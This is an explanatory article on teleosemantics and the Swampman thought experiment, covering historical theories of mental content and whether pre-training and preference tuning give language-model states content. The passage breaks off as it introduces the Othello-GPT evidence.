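# Training history and the content of AI states: teleosemantics, Swampman and networks with identical weights

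## Background: mental content, neural network training and the Swampman case

In the philosophy of mind, the content of an internal state is what the state is about, or how it represents the world as being. The belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining, so the weather can make it correct or incorrect. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content by functions. These theories usually hold that a state's content depends partly on what earlier states of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Training sets the numbers inside an artificial neural network, and some philosophers now ask whether that history helps to fix what the network's states are about. An answer would not settle whether any network understands or feels anything, because having content does not entail understanding or consciousness.

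### Content, vehicle and error

An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses a sheet of crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. The state of the person's brain that does the representing is the vehicle, a physical item with a location and a duration. Its content is *cat*, but on this occasion it is aimed at the paper. The content does not fit the paper, so the person misrepresents it. Vehicles need not be brain states. In a neural network, the obvious candidates are patterns of activations, the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output.

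Simple theories of content have trouble explaining error. Suppose that a state represented whatever causes it. Since paper caused the cat-state this time, the state would mean something like *cat or crumpled paper*, and the glimpse would be accurate. Nobody could ever get anything wrong on such a theory, because whatever caused a state would be part of its content. A better theory has to pick out some causes as the right ones. Much of the appeal of history is that past events might determine that a state is supposed to respond to cats, even when it responds to paper. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the explanation of error among the advantages of teleosemantic theories and attributes the controversy over them to their consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

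### Twin Earth, and what it leaves open

Internalism, in the definition of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, is the view that contents depend only on properties of our bodies, such as our brains. Externalists deny this. The best-known argument on their side comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in the 1970s described a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in every respect but one. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Now take two people who are physically alike. One learned the word "water" on Earth; the other learned it on Twin Earth, around the lookalike. Neither knows any chemistry. Each looks at a glass at home and says "Here's a glass of water." According to Putnam they are talking about different substances, and each of them is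 right. Whatever makes the difference lies outside their skins. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two cannot be quite exact duplicates. Philosophers generally let this pass.)

The two speakers differ both in their current surroundings and in their surroundings when they learned the word, and Putnam's story does not show which difference matters. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* distinguishes the two possibilities with terms from the philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig. Synchronic externalism is the view that content depends on a thinker's current environment and dispositions to respond to it. Diachronic externalism, or historical externalism, is the view that content depends partly on the thinker's past interactions with the environment.

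These views disagree about speakers who move from one planet to the other. Suppose a woman who grew up on Earth wakes up on Twin Earth, points at a glass of the local liquid and calls it water. She may well be speaking the truth if her present surroundings and dispositions fix the content of her words, but if her past fixes it, she still means the liquid she grew up with, and what she says is false. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) takes the historical view in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, where he holds that once the two speakers have switched planets, each is wrong about what is in the glass.

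### How training sets the weights of a network

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results on. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

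Before training the weights are usually random and the outputs worthless. To improve them, developers need a measure of how bad they are. They use a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones and small when they are close. For each weight, a computer can work out how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

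w_new = w_old − (learning rate) × (gradient of the loss)

The learning rate is a small number that controls the size of the step.

A network with one weight illustrates the rule. The network multiplies its input by w, and its training data is a single example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The loss is the square of the error. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so raising w would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28, and after thirty steps it equals 3 to six decimal places. Training a large network follows the same procedure but adjusts billions of weights at once, usually with small batches of examples and some refinements to the step.

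Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes it, the network receives part of a string of text from a large collection and has to predict what comes next. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes the task as missing-word prediction. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece of text that followed, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss compares the prediction only with the text, not with the cats, cities or chemical reactions that the text describes. This matters to philosophers who want to know what pre-training selects for.

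Post-training adjusts the same weights further. Developers may use examples of instructions with good responses, results that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum, or people's preferences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

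A trained network consists of a file of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. To answer a question, a computer needs only these and the question, not the training data, the gradients or the earlier weights. In the one-weight example, training from a starting weight of 5 also ends at 3, as does training on a different example in which the input 1 should give 3. Someone could also type in the number. An engineer who examined the result could not tell which of these had happened. Large networks do carry traces of their training data, and a language model may reproduce a passage that appeared often in that data. But these traces are in the current weights, so any network with the same design and weights would reproduce the passage equally well, whatever its history.

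### Davidson's story and Davidson's verdict

Davidson introduced Swampman, a being with a person's physical structure but not their history, in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1986 presidential address to a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, published in 1987. In the story, Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. No one can tell Swampman from Davidson. It seems to recognize his friends and return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, his project of asking how an interpreter could work out from scratch what a stranger's words mean.

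Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts. Part of his reasoning is almost a point about vocabulary, since recognizing and remembering plainly involve a past. Swampman cannot recognize anybody, because it "never cognized anything in the first place", and it cannot remember a house it has never entered. Most people can accept that much. Davidson goes further with the word "house", arguing that Swampman did not learn the sound in a context that would give it Davidson's meaning, or any other meaning.

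The story alone hardly supports so strong a claim. Davidson's argument for it comes ten pages later and concerns ordinary speakers. If only sightings of the moon cause someone to hold a certain sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon." Davidson argued that if causes did not bear on meaning in this way, nobody could find out what anyone else meant or thought. A person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but thought and language as a whole must rest on direct historical connections with things. Davidson remarked that this argument does not depend on science fiction, so Swampman illustrates the view more than it supports it. A reader who finds the verdict absurd still has to answer the argument about interpretation.

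Interpreters need causal ties between words and things, but it is less obvious that those ties must lie in the past. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* reports that Lepore and Ludwig found a tension here. A radical interpreter matches a speaker's sentences with the features of the surroundings that prompt them, and can ignore how the speaker learned the words. Such an interpreter would understand Swampman. Davidson apparently came to regret inventing the creature.

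Davidson used the Swampman case to address a problem about self-knowledge. People normally know what they think without consulting evidence. This knowledge looks doubtful if what they think depends partly on outside facts they don't know. Davidson hoped to preserve it while keeping externalism, the view that outside facts help determine what a person thinks. Swampman supports externalism by showing, more directly than Twin Earth, that two physically similar people can differ in what they mean. Davidson used sunburn to show that thoughts can differ in this way and still be in the head. Two patches of skin can be in exactly the same condition even though the sun burned only one of them. Only that patch is sunburned, yet sunburn is a condition of the skin. Likewise, a thought can be a state of the brain even though its causes help make it the thought it is. Davidson acknowledged that a doctor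 who looks only at the skin cannot tell sunburn from an identical condition with another cause, but replied that a thinker is not in the doctor's position, because having a thought does not involve inspecting an object in the mind.

The history that matters to Davidson is one speaker's dealings with houses, friends and the moon. His account doesn't appeal to selection or evolution, and it makes no claim about what any part of the brain is for. So Davidson was not a teleosemanticist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) labels his theory historical but not teleological. The difference affects what Swampman would need in order to start thinking. In a footnote, Davidson denied suggesting that an accidentally or artificially created object could not think. On his account, Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history.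 According to Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998), Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two of the leading teleosemanticists, set a stricter condition, that learning cannot begin without the right evolutionary ancestry. On their view, Swampman could at most go through a replica of learning.

### From illustration to objection

Similar stories predate Davidson's 1987 Swampman case, and Davidson credited Stephen Stich with a very similar one. According to the early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that comes together by accident in 1976 to argue that the parts of an animal could have functions without any history of selection. The Swampman case extends this challenge to content. If content requires functions, and functions require selection, then the states of a creature that arose by chance are about nothing.

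Lalor sets out the teleosemantic reasoning in two premises. Content requires normativity, meaning some standard by which a state can be right or wrong, and there is nothing normative about a thing that is the only one of its kind. It follows that Swampman has no content. In one of Lalor's examples, a man is having a heart attack when a molecular double of him appears, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man, because selection favored hearts for pumping blood, but not with the double, whose "heart" was never for anything. Teleosemanticists apply the same reasoning to the parts of the brain that represent. Critics find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts, and conclude that content cannot depend on selection.

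The American philosopher Jerry Fodor also used the case against theories like Davidson's. In a passage that *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes from a 1994 book, Fodor maintains that Swampman thinks it is Wednesday and that water is wet. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would, since Swampman shares Davidson's dispositions, and for Fodor what would happen is what matters. By then, the case was being used against the kind of theory it had first been used to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even presents it as a potential objection that Davidson raised to his own theory. That is hard to reconcile with the essay, where Davidson states his verdict without qualification and then relies on it.

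Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a history, but it is unclear whether that history is of a kind that bears on content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses Swampman to raise the question of whether content requires the right historical origin or can also arise from learning, design and the role a state plays within a system. For networks, this leads to three questions. The first is whether content depends on the history of optimization that produced the weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likens the pressure to reduce the loss to natural selection, while Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is less clear that these models undergo selection of the relevant kind. The second is whether two networks with identical weights can differ in content because their histories differ. For example, a weight of 3 may have decreased from 5 in one network and increased from 1 in the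 other. The third is whether, if history does matter, a system that runs on its weights alone can know what its own history was.

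## The view that a history of selection fixes content

The case for this view starts with mistakes, such as taking a horse in fog for a dog. If a state represents whatever causes it, such mistakes are impossible, because the "dog" state that the horse sets off means *dog or horse in fog* and is therefore accurate.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Fodor, because the theory replaces the content *dog* with a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". *The Teleological Theory of Representation* calls the problem "disjunctivitis" and finds it in desires too. A desire usually has side effects besides the result its owner wanted, and if a desire were for whatever it brings about, it would be for those side effects too. The problem can also arise without any error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one man's talk about his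 childhood dog reminds another man of the cat he had as a child. The second man's thought is about a cat and isn't mistaken, but talk about a dog caused it.

One solution is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as clear daylight. This requires an account of what makes conditions good, and defining them as the conditions in which people get things right would be circular. Even Fodor's theory, a rival to the historical ones, refers to an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose senses and brain are working properly. Senses and brains work properly when they perform their functions, and historical theorists think they can explain functions without mentioning content.

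The same gap appears in neuroscience. People often see faces in electrical outlets. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) suppose for the sake of argument that a face-sensitive area of the brain responds to outlets just as it does to faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area's activity represents *face or face-like object*, so responding to an outlet is not an error. It becomes an error once the area has a task, such as identifying other people. Nobody assigned the brain that task, so something else must have given it the task, and historical theorists say that selection did.

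### How past selection sets a standard

An item's selected-effects function is what items of its kind did in the past that explains why they are still there. The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early version of this idea in the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition counts too many effects as functions. Suppose that a man grabs a pole, and an electric current runs through him and stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and is still there because it does, but nobody would say that this is what the grip is for. Later definitions therefore require the explanation to involve selection. On Neander's 1991 definition, a part of an organism has the function of doing what parts of its type did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favor the genes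 behind that part.

Hearts show how this produces a standard. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise. The pumping kept animals alive, and the noise did nothing for them. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts, so pumping explains why there are hearts today. A heart that has stopped still belongs to that line of descent, so it still has the function of pumping and is failing to perform it. A stone has no such history, so it isn't failing at anything when it doesn't pump.

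Saying that hearts are supposed to pump, in this sense, describes their past and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Proponents want a standard this limited because they are trying to explain content by facts that do not already involve minds or purposes.

Defenders of this view also have reasons for basing functions on the past. If a thing's function were just something it is now disposed to do, a stopped heart would not have the function of pumping, and so could not fail at it. Future benefits are no better as a basis for functions. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that far too many effects might help an organism in some circumstance, if only through a string of lucky accidents, and that a future benefit does not straightforwardly explain why a thing is there now. Some theorists count only recent selection, because penguins' flippers are not for flying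 even though selection favored their ancestors' forelimbs for flight.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to explain how functions determine content. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. Suppose a system responds to a state R with behavior B, and the function of the system is to achieve some result E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle about, so the call that makes monkeys look up means that there is an eagle. The same account works inside a single animal, where the visual system acts as the caller and the motor system as the listeners.

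Papineau then imagines that the monkeys are so jumpy that clouds and airplanes set off most of their eagle calls. If a call's usual cause determined its meaning, the call would mean *cloud or airplane*. On Papineau's account, the calls set off by clouds and airplanes are false, however common they are. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, and the monkeys have the call because of the occasions when there was an eagle. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

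### Four theories of which history matters

Historical theorists agree that functions supply the standard. They disagree about which part of the history settles what a state is about.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. Where only people ring doorbells, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people began to make doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, a ring would no longer indicate this. A ring without a visitor shows that rings there do not indicate visitors, so indication cannot be false. Dretske held that representation can be false because it depends on function. R represents C if some process recruited R to cause a movement because R indicated C.

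Learning is one such process. In Shea's example, an animal sees a light, reaches to the right and gets a peanut, and the reward makes it more likely to reach to the right the next time. The light produces an inner state, which comes to control the reach because the light indicates a peanut on the right. From then on that state represents a peanut on the right, and it misrepresents if an experimenter turns on the light without providing a peanut. Evolution supplied the capacity to learn, but the state gets its function from learning within the animal's lifetime. Dretske's condition requires that the state never occur without the peanut during learning, and Fodor doubted that real cases meet it.

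Millikan looks instead at what she calls the consumer of a state, the system that responds to it. A honeybee returning from a source of nectar performs a dance, and other bees fly in the direction and for the distance that correspond to the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 meters toward the sun. Such flights helped bees survive and reproduce when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents that there is nectar 400 meters toward the sun. In general, a state's content is the condition it had to match in the past for the consumer's response to contribute to the selection of such consumers. The bees' success also depended on gravity, but Millikan excludes it from the content because it does not vary from dance to dance. The dances only had to match the location of the nectar often enough for the bees to benefit.

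This theory also covers states that no ancestor had. Such states can have what Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls derived functions, which come from the functions of the mechanisms that produce them. If infants have a mechanism that evolved to track individuals by their faces, the state it forms when a baby learns to recognize its father has the function of tracking him, although he played no part in the mechanism's evolution. Shea accepts this for faces but not for general-purpose learning. When someone learns to recognize a loon's song, the resulting state might have the function of tracking loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound, and the learning mechanism's general function of finding patterns does not determine which. Millikan has a second answer for some of these cases, because she holds that learning from reward is itself a selection process.

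Neander ties content to the system that produces a state. A visual system has the function of responding to something if selection favored the system partly because that thing caused it to go into a certain state. On Neander's theory, a visual state represents red if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to red. Light reflected by a red object and stimulation of the retina also cause the state, but Neander excludes both from its content. Selection favored responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. The theory covers only perception. Neander leaves thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow cannot have caused, to another part of the theory of content.

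Shea's theory has more parts and starts from the outcomes that a system produces robustly, despite interference and from many starting points. Such an outcome is a task function of the system if natural selection or learning has stabilized it, or if it has helped to keep the organism alive. Deliberate design can also give a system task functions, but Shea sets it aside as a source of original content because a designer's intentions already have content. Other theorists would extend the list of processes that create task functions, and one proposal includes any process in which some items last and others do not, even without copying.

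To have content, a state must also have a relation to the world that the system can exploit. The relation may be a correlation with a condition, which need only be more likely when the state occurs, not certain as in Dretske's theory. Or it may be a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside. For example, rats have place cells, brain cells that are active at particular locations. The pattern of which cells activate together matches the distances between the locations, and rats use this pattern to plan routes. The content of a state is the condition or structure that most directly explains how the system performs its task functions. Egan notes in a summary of the theory that the system must also process its states by an algorithm crucial to that performance, and that the appeal to past stabilization has consequences for creatures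 like Swampman.

Shea illustrates the theory with a device that moves along a line until it reaches a target. One internal quantity tracks the position of the device, another is fixed, and the difference between them drives the wheels. If the target is at 10 and the device is at 4, the difference is 6 and the device rolls forward. If someone pushes it past the target to 13, the difference is −3 and it rolls back. If learning stabilized this behavior because there was a reward at the target, then reaching the target is a task function of the device. The first quantity represents position, because its correlation with position explains how the device gets to the target from anywhere on the line.

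### What the frog represents

Philosophers have long tested these theories on the frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In the wild, such things are often flies, which nourish the frog. If an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past a frog and it snaps at the pellet, the theories differ on whether the frog's visual state was false.

On Millikan's theory, a frog's perceptual state is false when it leads the frog to snap at a pellet. The frog's prey-catching system consumes this state, and ancestral snaps contributed to the selection of that system only when there was food where the frog snapped. The state therefore means that there is frog food there, and a pellet is not food.

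On Neander's theory the state was true. A frog's eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favored them for that sensitivity. It favored a response to small, dark, moving things, because enough of them were nutritious, and the pellet is small, dark and moving. A frog can still misrepresent. One with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will attack an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small dark things moving past.

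Dretske's theory is harder to apply, as he saw from the case of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The pull of magnetic north guides them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets have the function of indicating a lack of oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and the history fits both functions. In 1986 Dretske concluded that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting a thing have states with determinate content, because no fixed list of nearby signs would cover everything their states respond to. On that version, the frog's innate state has no determinate content, so the question about the pellet has no definite answer.

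By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for content. The content of the frog's state then depends on what the state indicated, with a probability of 1, during selection. If ancestral frogs sometimes snapped at seeds blowing past, the state did not indicate food. It may well have indicated something small, dark and moving, in which case the frog's response to the pellet would not be an error. But it would equally have indicated a certain pattern of light on the retina, and the strict definition of indication gives no reason to choose the object over the pattern as the content.

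Shea answers that the state represents something "flyish" at a particular place. Different cells in the frog's retina set off snaps in different directions, and the task function of each snap is to catch a fly at the corresponding spot. A cell's activity may correlate better with a pattern on the retina than with flies, but the pattern helps to explain the catch only because it correlates with a fly. The cell's correlation with flies explains the catch directly, so it fixes the content, even if it is weaker. The frog need not be able to tell flies from other small dark things. On this theory, as on Millikan's, the state is false when the pellet triggers it.

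| Theory | What settles the content | What the frog's state represents | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | When the consumer's response contributed to its selection | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | What selection favored the visual system for responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Dretske, 1986 | What the state has the function of indicating, given an ability to learn new signs | Nothing determinate | No definite answer |
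| Dretske, 1988 | What the state has the function of indicating | Something small, dark and moving, or a pattern on the retina | No |
| Shea | What most directly explains success at a stabilized task | Something flyish at a particular place | Yes |

These theories disagree about the same frog with the same ancestors. The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrated the disagreement with a story about color-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy it, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. The state represents red on Neander's theory and the absence of snorf on Millikan's. Pietroski thinks Millikan's result is absurd, since kimu would eagerly join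 a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts the result, and Shea accepts it for kimu that are simple enough.

Neither side relies on such stories alone. Neander appeals to the science of vision, in which the brain represents the visible features of a thing before any invisible ones. She uses the details of how toads process images of their prey to argue that they too represent something small, dark and moving, according to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*. Carolyn Price, who holds a theory close to Millikan's, replies that contents should make sense of behavior, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at a sunrise. The two sides may be answering different questions. An account of how a frog's eye picks out a target would leave out nutrition, but an account of why frogs snap at all has to include it. If so, a history of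 selection does not single out one content until a theorist has decided what the content is supposed to explain. The same would be true of a history of training, including a language model's.

### How much indeterminacy remains

Critics say this spread of answers is a defect. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines a theory as having the indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. Fodor argued that every selectional theory has this problem. If all the small dark moving things in a frog's pond were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would have been equally good for the frog, and natural selection could not have favored one over the other.

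The usual reply is that selection for a property requires the property to have made a causal difference. Pumping and thumping always went together in hearts, but only pumping helped. This rules out effects that merely accompany the useful one, but it doesn't decide between successive effects in one causal chain. Neander's example is a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's hemoglobin. The animal takes up more oxygen, which lets it graze on higher ground, so it eats better and resists disease. Selection favored the gene for all of these effects. In the same way, it favored the frog's detector both for responding to small dark moving things and for getting the frog fed.

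To go further, a theory needs a rule for picking out one link. Papineau proposes that the specific function of a part is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, because if it pumps properly and the body still gets no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault. Millikan and Neander each have their own rule, so they can each give a fairly definite answer about the frog. Another objection is that Millikan's rule makes contents too detailed, because snapping at a fly did not benefit an ancestral frog if the fly carried a disease or a hungry crow was nearby. Shea, whose theory faces a similar objection, replies that good causal explanations do not list every mishap that did not occur.

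Some indeterminacy remains. Shea chose the word "flyish" because nothing in the frog's history or behavior determines whether the content is *fly* or *flying nutritious object*, and he argues that we should not expect so simple a system to draw that distinction. This seems reasonable. By the definition in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory is at fault only when there is a single right answer that it fails to give. Few people would insist that there is one for a frog, but they would for a person who thinks about flies. Shea replies that people can combine concepts, which lets them draw distinctions that a frog cannot, but his theory does not cover concepts.

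### The charge that selection presupposes representation

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises a more recent objection, which concerns how a physical system that represents nothing could become one that represents something. Wu grants that teleosemantics may be right about what determines the content of existing representations, and that natural selection does not itself involve representation. But on a teleosemantic theory, a state that varies with the surroundings is a representation only if other parts of the system use it in the right way. Wu argues that a system which uses its states in that way is already using them as representations, so the explanation assumes what it was meant to explain. Explaining the earlier use in the same way only moves the problem back a step. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication.

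Papineau had already offered an answer to a worry of this kind. He agrees that a state represents something only if a consumer interprets it, but he thinks interpreting is a way of acting, not a further thought. A monkey interprets a call as meaning *eagle* by doing what is appropriate when there is an eagle, and it does not first need a thought with that content.

Suppose that a mutation connects a light-sensitive cell to a muscle, so that the animal jerks away when a shadow falls on it. Some shadows come from predators, so animals with the connection leave more offspring. On a historical theory, the cell's activity has no content in the first of these animals, because it has no selected function. In later generations it has both. The theory can therefore explain how content begins without assuming an earlier state that already had it.

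Wu considers the suggestion that one might simply describe the physical states, and replies that this does not yet explain why they count as representations. A teleosemanticist can answer that being a representation just is having this kind of history and use, much as being water just is being H2O. A critic may reject that identification, but this is a disagreement about what representation is and does not show that the explanation is circular. Wu's definition of a vicious presupposition also helps the defense, since a presupposition is vicious only if the organization it assumes cannot be derived from features that are not representational. A biologist could describe the wiring from cell to muscle without mentioning content.

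The objection is stronger against more ambitious versions of the theory. Wu is asking about states that a system uses in ways that are sensitive to what they are about, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organization, not just to an observer. A shadow detector may not qualify. Selection can explain how detectors arise and spread, but this falls far short of explaining thoughts about democracy or quarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most serious objection to teleological theories, but adds that no other naturalistic theory has solved the problem either. Quarks are particularly difficult because they are everywhere, so no ancestor can have gained an advantage by responding differently when they were absent.

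## Selection history applied to language models

Philosophers dispute whether training gives functions to the states inside a neural network, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping. Even if it does, that would not settle what a language model's states are about. A state that becomes active when a model reads about Paris might represent the city, what people believe about the city, or just the words that tend to appear near "Paris". On a historical theory, the answer depends on which of these explains why training produced and kept the state.

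In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that such states can be about the city. The paper first appeared online in 2023, and the final version was published in 2026. Its title adapts a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols and find other strings, but never learns what any of them stand for. The same problem seems to arise for a language model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text.

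### How text might connect a model with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from theories like those of Millikan, Neander and Shea. First, an internal state has to carry information about something through a causal connection with it, and the system has to use that information. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information. The second condition is meant to allow for error, which carrying information does not do by itself.

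They think that human writing satisfies the first condition. People who write about rain have usually seen rain, so rain affects which words follow which, and training carries this effect into the weights. The connection is indirect, but so is people's connection to much of what they think about, including quarks and ancient cities. Goldstein and Levinstein add in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a state can carry information about something that didn't cause it. For example, a barometer reading carries information about a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

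In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models depend completely on such mediation, whereas a person who reads about quarks has also seen and touched many things. A thought experiment in an early version of the paper makes this difference look like one of degree. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its data would be far richer than text, but it would still learn only from records of people's dealings with the world.

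The first condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries some information about its causes. It is harder to tell whether training selects a model's states for carrying information about the world.

### The argument from post-training

Suppose that a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and that many of the writers in its training data got this wrong. Pre-training may then have taught it to give "Sydney" a high probability. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a rater who knows the facts will prefer "Canberra". One common method, direct preference optimization, turns each comparison into a loss:

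loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ / p₁ at the start) − log(p₂ / p₂ at the start)])

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, p₂ is the probability of the other answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far tuning moves the model from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and tuning doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the loss falls to 0.22.

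According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, tuning of this kind adds a standard that goes beyond language. When raters reward factual accuracy, success depends on what the capital of Australia is, not on how often people write "Sydney". States that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about such facts, so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make things up, but a state that fails to perform its function, as a stopped heart does, can still have content because there is something for it to get right.

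*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* supports this argument by contrasting pre-training with human evaluation. In pre-training, the probabilities of words drive the changes to the weights, but human evaluators reject an inappropriate answer because it is inappropriate. The fit between answers and facts therefore helps explain how the model came to behave as it does, and is not just a lucky side effect.

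*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that fine-tuning makes little difference, because the model learns to predict tokens, or pieces of text, throughout training. On this account, if the model had beliefs, they would be about correlations between tokens. The account fits tuning on example answers fairly well, because the model does learn to predict those answers. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model writes its own answer and the reward depends on how good that answer is, so there is no correct next token to predict.

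Another objection comes from Grindrod, a philosopher of language who prefers to explain the meaning of a model's outputs by the public language it uses. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote Grindrod as saying that preference tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", cannot be the difference between having content and lacking it. People ask whether models mean anything because models write impressively, and they do so before any preference tuning. It would be odd if the answer depended on a step that contributes so little to that writing.

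Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressive performance are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complicated system might do remarkable things without any. A small change in training can also introduce a new standard of success even if it hardly improves the model. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, since a frog's visual state has content on most historical theories even though frogs do nothing very impressive. Grindrod's premise is also weaker than it was. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

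The reply leaves a related worry, which is that most of the states a chatbot uses already existed before tuning began. If the model's answers about Paris were already good, tuning may have left the relevant states alone. Factual accuracy would then not explain why those states arose, and it may not explain why they are still there. Tuning may therefore give functions of this kind to fewer states than the argument suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière do limit the argument to subjects on which tuning emphasized accuracy, and they accept that a network that reached the same weights by pre-training alone would lack any content that only tuning can supply.

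### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument is more tentative. The pre-training loss depends only on text, so the immediate function of any state it shapes is to help predict text. However, a state might do this by tracking what the text is about. For example, thousands of different sentences could tell the reader of a story that a lamp is on. A model could memorize what tends to follow each sentence, or it could keep a record of whether the lamp is on and use that record after any of them. They argue that training favors keeping a record, because there are far more possible descriptions than situations.

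They support this with a result about compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a piece of text to which a model gives probability p, so one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8. The sum of these lengths is the pre-training loss, apart from the choice of units, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. If a structured process produced the text, the shortest encoding will usually reflect that structure. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point with a physics textbook, which a system with some grasp of physics can predict more easily.

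Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of success. If a prompt pairs the names of some colors with their numerical codes and asks for the code of another color, whether the answer is good depends on the colors. This suggestion is hard to combine with a historical theory, because a prompt changes only the activations, and past success at the task in the prompt cannot explain a state that has only just appeared.

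### Evidence from Othello-GPT

The main evidence for the argument from pre-training comes from a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on some simple feature of the previous move.

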